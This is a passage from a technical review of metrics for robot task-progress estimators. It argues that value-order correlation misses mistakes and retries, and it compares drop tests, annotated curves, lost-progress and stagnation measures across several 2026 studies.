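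This corrects VOC for mistakes but not for pauses. If the robot hesitates for three seconds and nobody marks the hesitation as a mistake, the curve keeps rising, because progress within a stage is still calculated from elapsed time.

### How often do experts make mistakes?

ReSTEP gives an unusually direct answer, at least for two tasks. Every recording in it ends in success.

| Recordings | Number | With at least one mistake |
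|---|---|---|
| Parcels, expert demonstrations | 1,953 | 18 (0.9%) |
| Bottles, expert demonstrations | 959 | 66 (6.9%) |
| Bottles, robot acting alone with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73%) |

The assumption that experts don't undo their work almost always holds for parcels. It fails in about one bottle demonstration in fifteen, and usually fails for a robot acting mostly by itself. But the 400 marked mistakes in the bottle recordings are short, averaging 55 frames, or just under two seconds, and together they cover about 3% of the frames within stages.

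As with VOC, such short mistakes hardly affect the score. If a 600-frame recording contains one mistake of 55 frames, a clock baseline still has a correlation of at least 0.98 with the annotated curve. Even after replacing frame numbers with annotated progress, an evaluator therefore has to look at the moments when brief mistakes happen to see whether an estimator misses them.

### What happens to the estimate at a retry?

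Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, scored progress estimates against annotations for four tasks on a real robot arm: putting a spoon on a plate, stacking three blocks, folding a towel, and putting a cylinder in a drawer. Annotators marked each retry, the moment when the operator begins to correct an error such as a missed grasp. A good estimate should be lower at that moment than shortly before, and rise again as the correction takes effect.

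ReTVL, the paper's own estimator, starts from Robometer and learns from 30 annotated recordings of each task. Away from retries, it learns to predict normalised time. Around a retry, it learns from pairs of moments labelled only by which should have the higher value. RECAP-Value, one of the estimators the paper compares it with, also starts from Robometer but learns only from the number of steps left until success.

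The main test measures how far the estimate drops around each retry. The drop at a frame is the difference between the highest estimate of the past second and the current one. Qin and colleagues compared the largest drop within a second of each retry with the largest drops in stretches far from any retry. Drop AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if every retry has a larger drop than any of those stretches. The next two columns compare the estimate at the retry with the average estimates over the second before and the second after.

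| Estimator | VOC | Drop AUC | Lower at the retry than before | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.264 | 33% | 92% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.237 | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.372 | 30% | 85% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.797 | 74% | 97% |

Robometer has the highest VOC and the lowest drop AUC. At 91% of the retries, its estimate was no lower than its average over the preceding second, so it mostly kept rising while the operator fumbled. A clock baseline would score 0% in the fourth column and 100% in the last, so a rise after the retry is evidence of recovery only if the estimate fell first.

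VOC couldn't have revealed this, because Qin and colleagues calculated it only on successful recordings without retries. VOC's assumption is most plausible for those recordings, so this is the right way to use it, but it excludes every recording in which an estimator could miss a retry. Successes without a retry were also uncommon, making up only 22 of the 120 training recordings. If the 80 test recordings had a similar mix, each VOC is an average over about 15 videos, and the difference between 0.994 and 0.987 is meaningless.

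ReTVL has an advantage on the drop test because its training labels describe the pattern that the test measures. But another experiment suggests that labelled drops alone aren't enough. Qin and colleagues trained a version of the model on a progress curve instead of on comparisons between pairs, and they drew drops into the curve by hand around each retry. This version's VOC was 0.994, as high as Robometer's, but its drop AUC was only 0.510. They suspect that it learned the shape of the curve without learning what a mistake looks like.

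Qin and colleagues tested whether these drops matter for training a robot. They trained policies on larger sets of recordings that contained both good and bad stretches, and ran each policy in 20 trials per task.

| Task | Equal weights | Weighted with RECAP-Value | Weighted with ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
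| Use a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

RECAP-Value and ReTVL have almost the same VOC, but the policies trained with them succeeded in 50 and 64 of 80 trials, respectively. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the policy, training data and weighting rule were the same, this is some of the best evidence that VOC misses something that matters in practice.

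The weights suggest why. Annotators had marked harmful blocks of actions in the test recordings. RECAP-Value gave a positive weight to 74% of these blocks, ReTVL to only 21%, and Robometer to 90%. Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy with Robometer's weights, so their effect on a robot is untested.

### When should the correlation with time fall?

In the retry experiments, mistakes briefly interrupted recordings that mostly showed progress. When mistakes fill much of a video, even a simple correlation with frame number becomes informative, as long as the evaluator doesn't assume that a higher correlation is better.

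Schroeder and colleagues used their simulated kitchen videos in this way. They had inserted random movements into expert demonstrations, so they knew which frames were non-expert. Their estimator, ROVER, divides the task into subtasks and estimates progress on each. As the share of non-expert frames increased, the correlation between frame number and estimated progress fell considerably for ROVER but hardly changed for GVL and the similar method that keeps frames in order.

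The score should fall here because true progress also becomes less correlated with time. Suppose a robot approaches a cup for five frames and then moves at random, and true progress is 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 32, 36, 22, 26 and 15%. The rank correlation between true progress and time is 0.33. An estimator that scores 0.9 on this video must have reported progress that didn't happen.

This test requires only the share of non-expert frames, not a progress value for each frame. On its own, though, it can't distinguish an accurate estimator from one that outputs random numbers when movements are unusual, because the second estimator's correlation with time would fall too. Schroeder and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with a reference curve from the simulator, and ROVER's had the highest correlation with it. ROVER's correlation with frame number was lower than GVL's where progress shouldn't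 follow time, but higher on real videos from Open X-Embodiment, most of which are expert demonstrations in which it should.

The simulator's curve needs no human labels for individual frames, but Schroeder and colleagues chose by hand, for each subtask, how much the gripper's distance from the object counts relative to the object's distance from its goal. The straight path may also lead through an obstacle, so they add the distance to the next important position in the expert demonstration. This keeps a necessary detour from counting as lost progress.

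### Separate scores for clean and faulty recordings

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier developed VLAC, made this distinction a rule. Their Video Progress Benchmark uses VOC only on expert recordings and calculates a separate rank correlation with annotated progress on all recordings. It also reports mean absolute error and tests whether estimators detect individual gains and losses in progress.

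Annotators assigned progress values when the state of the task changed, using negative values for states worse than the start. A recording counts as expert if these values never fall, so even a skilled operator who drops an object produces a non-expert recording. Of the 35,230 annotated videos, 14,345 are non-expert. Zhai and colleagues deliberately recorded failures and recoveries, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often operators make mistakes.

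The table shows results for tasks that also occur in the training data of VLAC-CUT, the paper's new estimator. Both GVL rows use Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors are in percentage points.

| Estimator | VOC, expert | Correlation with annotations, expert | Correlation with annotations, non-expert | Error, expert | Error, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| GVL, ordered frames | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
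| GVL, shuffled frames | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 20.1 | 22.2 |

On expert recordings, correlation with annotated progress is practically the same as correlation with frame order, as expected when annotated progress never falls, so the labels add nothing to the ranking. On non-expert recordings, every estimator does worse, and the error of GVL with ordered frames doubles, even though its VOC is almost as good as VLAC-CUT's.

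Zhai and colleagues give no score for a clock baseline, so it's unclear how much of the 0.76 could come from elapsed time. A better test is whether an estimator can pick out the steps on which annotated progress fell. They measured this with average precision, which is 100% if the estimator ranks all of those steps above all the others. Over the whole benchmark, VLAC-CUT scored 39%, and no other estimator scored more than 22%. Shuffled GVL scored 9–11%, close to the lowest score of any estimator and probably not much better than chance.

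Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated progress better when it saw the frames in order than when they were shuffled. Its mean absolute error over the whole benchmark fell from 25.3 to 12.8 points, and its average precision for losses rose from 10% to 18%. Merely counting upwards wouldn't have made it better at finding losses. For this model at least, the benefit of keeping the information in the frame order outweighed the risk of the model using that order as a shortcut.

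Labels can also show whether a task was finished, which no score based on frame order can do. GVL with ordered frames and Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 87% of the final states correctly, slightly more than VLAC-CUT's 84%. But most of the recordings end in success, so a method that predicts success too often can still have high accuracy. On failed or incomplete endings, GVL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 42%, compared with 61% for VLAC-CUT.

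VLAC-CUT was trained on labels made under the same rules as the test labels, so part of its advantage may come from having learned how these annotators assign numbers. It did about as well on tasks absent from its training, so memorising tasks doesn't explain the advantage, but learning the labelling rules still could.

Zhai and colleagues used VLAC-CUT to cut idle and harmful stretches out of a robot's own attempts before training on them. In the last round of training, the resulting policies succeeded 80–95% of the time on four laboratory tasks, compared with 60–70% for policies trained on human demonstrations and corrections alone. The better policies also had more training data, and there was no comparison with uncut attempts, so the cutting may not explain all of the gain.

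### Measuring lost progress and stalls

A correlation summarises a whole curve in one number and doesn't say whether a low score came from a stall, a brief slip or a lasting loss. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, propose measures that separate these cases. (A PRM, or process reward model, is here a progress estimator.) Lost progress, which they call cumulative regret area, is the average distance below the best value so far:

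lost progress = (1/(*T* + 1)) Σ (max(*p*₀, …, *pₜ*) − *pₜ*)

where *p*₀ to *p*_T are the progress values. Two curves illustrate why duration matters. In the first, progress goes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and in the second 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each contains a single fall from 1 to 0, so a measure that adds up all the falls treats them as equal. Lost progress is 3/5 for the first and 1/5 for the second, because the second robot quickly repaired the damage.

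The second measure, the stagnation ratio, is the share of steps on which progress changes by less than a threshold. In the earlier dropped-cup example, true progress has a lost-progress score of 4 percentage points and no stagnation. The estimator that missed the drop has no lost progress and stagnates on two of its nine steps. Its error is much clearer from these scores than from its VOC of 0.99.

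Ji and colleagues use the measures to compare robots rather than estimators. Two policies for putting bread in a basket succeeded in only 2% and 4% of 50 simulated attempts. The first apparently lost work it had nearly completed. Its progress peaked at 93% on average, but was on average 26 points below the highest value it had reached so far. The second tended to get stuck. Its progress peaked at only 73% on average, and it stagnated on 65% of its steps, about twice as often as the first.

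This diagnosis is only as accurate as the estimator, Robo-Dopamine. With a clock baseline as the estimator, every robot would have zero lost progress. Ji and colleagues chose Robo-Dopamine because it correctly told progress from regress in 83% of 1,800 pairs of moments. But they drew those pairs only from stretches in which progress moved in one direction, so the test didn't include the point where a setback begins. An evaluator with annotated recordings could check the estimator directly by comparing the lost progress in its estimates with that in the labels.

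The stagnation ratio also depends on the video's sampling rate. Ji and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the estimator's noise on a static scene. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a threshold that 1% of random changes exceed is about 1.8 points. With one frame every two seconds, a robot that advances steadily for one minute gains 3.3 points per step and never counts as stagnating. With one frame per second, the same robot gains 1.7 points per step and counts as stagnating throughout. Ji and colleagues rejected another measure, the share of steps with a clear gain, because it has the same weakness.

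### How much do labels cost, and how reliable are they?

The quickest labels to produce are practical for a test set. In Qin and colleagues' study, marking retries took an average of 43 seconds per recording, or about an hour and a half for all 120 training recordings. At that rate, labeling 1,000 recordings would take 12 hours, but labeling the 76,000 demonstrations in DROID would take 900. VOC remains the only practical option for scoring a collection of that size. Reversed videos, as in Cycle-VOC, also need no manual labeling, but they contain no real mistakes.

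More detailed labels are less reproducible. Three annotators who marked the same retries disagreed by an average of 0.19 seconds about when the correction began, 0.51 seconds about when things had started to go wrong, and 0.66 seconds about when the robot had recovered. Half a second is a large part of a mistake that lasts two seconds, which is why Qin and colleagues train only on the start of the correction.

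Their labels also exclude collisions, failed corrections, objects that fall out of reach, and long errors such as picking up the wrong object. A high drop AUC therefore means that an estimator detects small errors that the operator promptly corrected, but it may still miss more serious ones.

#### How far should the curve fall?

Even perfect agreement about when a mistake began wouldn't show how much progress the robot lost. In ReSTEP, how far progress falls depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work the robot has to repeat. In the scanning example, the curve fell from 40% to 32% because the mistake lasted 20 frames. If the bottle had dropped back into the bin, the robot would have lost its earlier grasp as well as all its work on scanning.

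An estimator that correctly fell to 20% or lower would then differ from the reference by at least 16 points on average during the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the curve an "annotation-based proxy". They also publish the stage and error labels, so other researchers can build different curves from them.

Using ranks doesn't remove the problem, because the depth of the fall determines which earlier frames should rank above the frames during the mistake. The drop test is safer in this respect because it only checks whether the estimate falls near a retry. But it can't distinguish an estimate that falls by the right amount from one that falls to zero at every mistake.

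#### Order or accuracy?

ReSTEP's results also contain a conflict that better labels wouldn't resolve. Wang and colleagues compared SARM, the estimator from the T-shirt experiments, with their estimator, REMORA. Both learned from the same annotated curves. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and assigns a probability to each of 201 progress levels. An ambiguous image can produce several peaks in these probabilities, such as one early in the task and one late, and REMORA chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate.

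| Task | Estimator | Rho with annotated progress | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.988 | 1.77 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.959 | 3.31 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.978 | 3.47 |

On the bottle task, SARM orders the frames better, but REMORA's values are closer to the annotated progress. Rho and error can easily rank two estimators differently. Suppose ten frames have annotated progress of 10, 20, 30, up to 100%. An estimator that is always 5 points too low has a rho of 1 and an average error of 5 points. Another estimator gets nine frames exactly right but gives the third frame 75% instead of 30%. Its average error is lower, at 4.5 points, but its rho is only 0.88.

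Which estimator is better depends on the use. If changes in the estimate serve as a reward, the first estimator's rewards are correct, because its constant error cancels out. The second would give the robot a large undeserved reward, then penalize it for continuing correctly. But the second is better for deciding whether the task is finished, because its last value is exactly right. Publishing both numbers lets readers choose the estimator that suits their use.

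However, neither number is a good measure of how the estimators handle mistakes, because 95 of the 120 bottle recordings in the test set contain none. A clock baseline would score 1 on each of those 95. Even if it averaged only 0.90 on the other 25, its overall rho would be 0.979, slightly above SARM's and well above REMORA's.

The absolute error would penalise a clock that can't predict how long each stage will take, but it is almost as insensitive to missed mistakes as value-order correlation is. On the bottle task, the annotated curve falls by about 9 points during a mistake of average length. An estimator that stayed level would be off by about 5 points on average during the mistakes, which make up 3% of the frames. Missing every mistake would therefore add roughly 0.15 points to its overall error, and perhaps as much again during the recoveries. The gap between REMORA and SARM is 0.16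 points, so it could reflect their handling of mistakes or small differences in the other 97% of the frames. Separate scores for the 25 recordings with mistakes would help tell these explanations apart.
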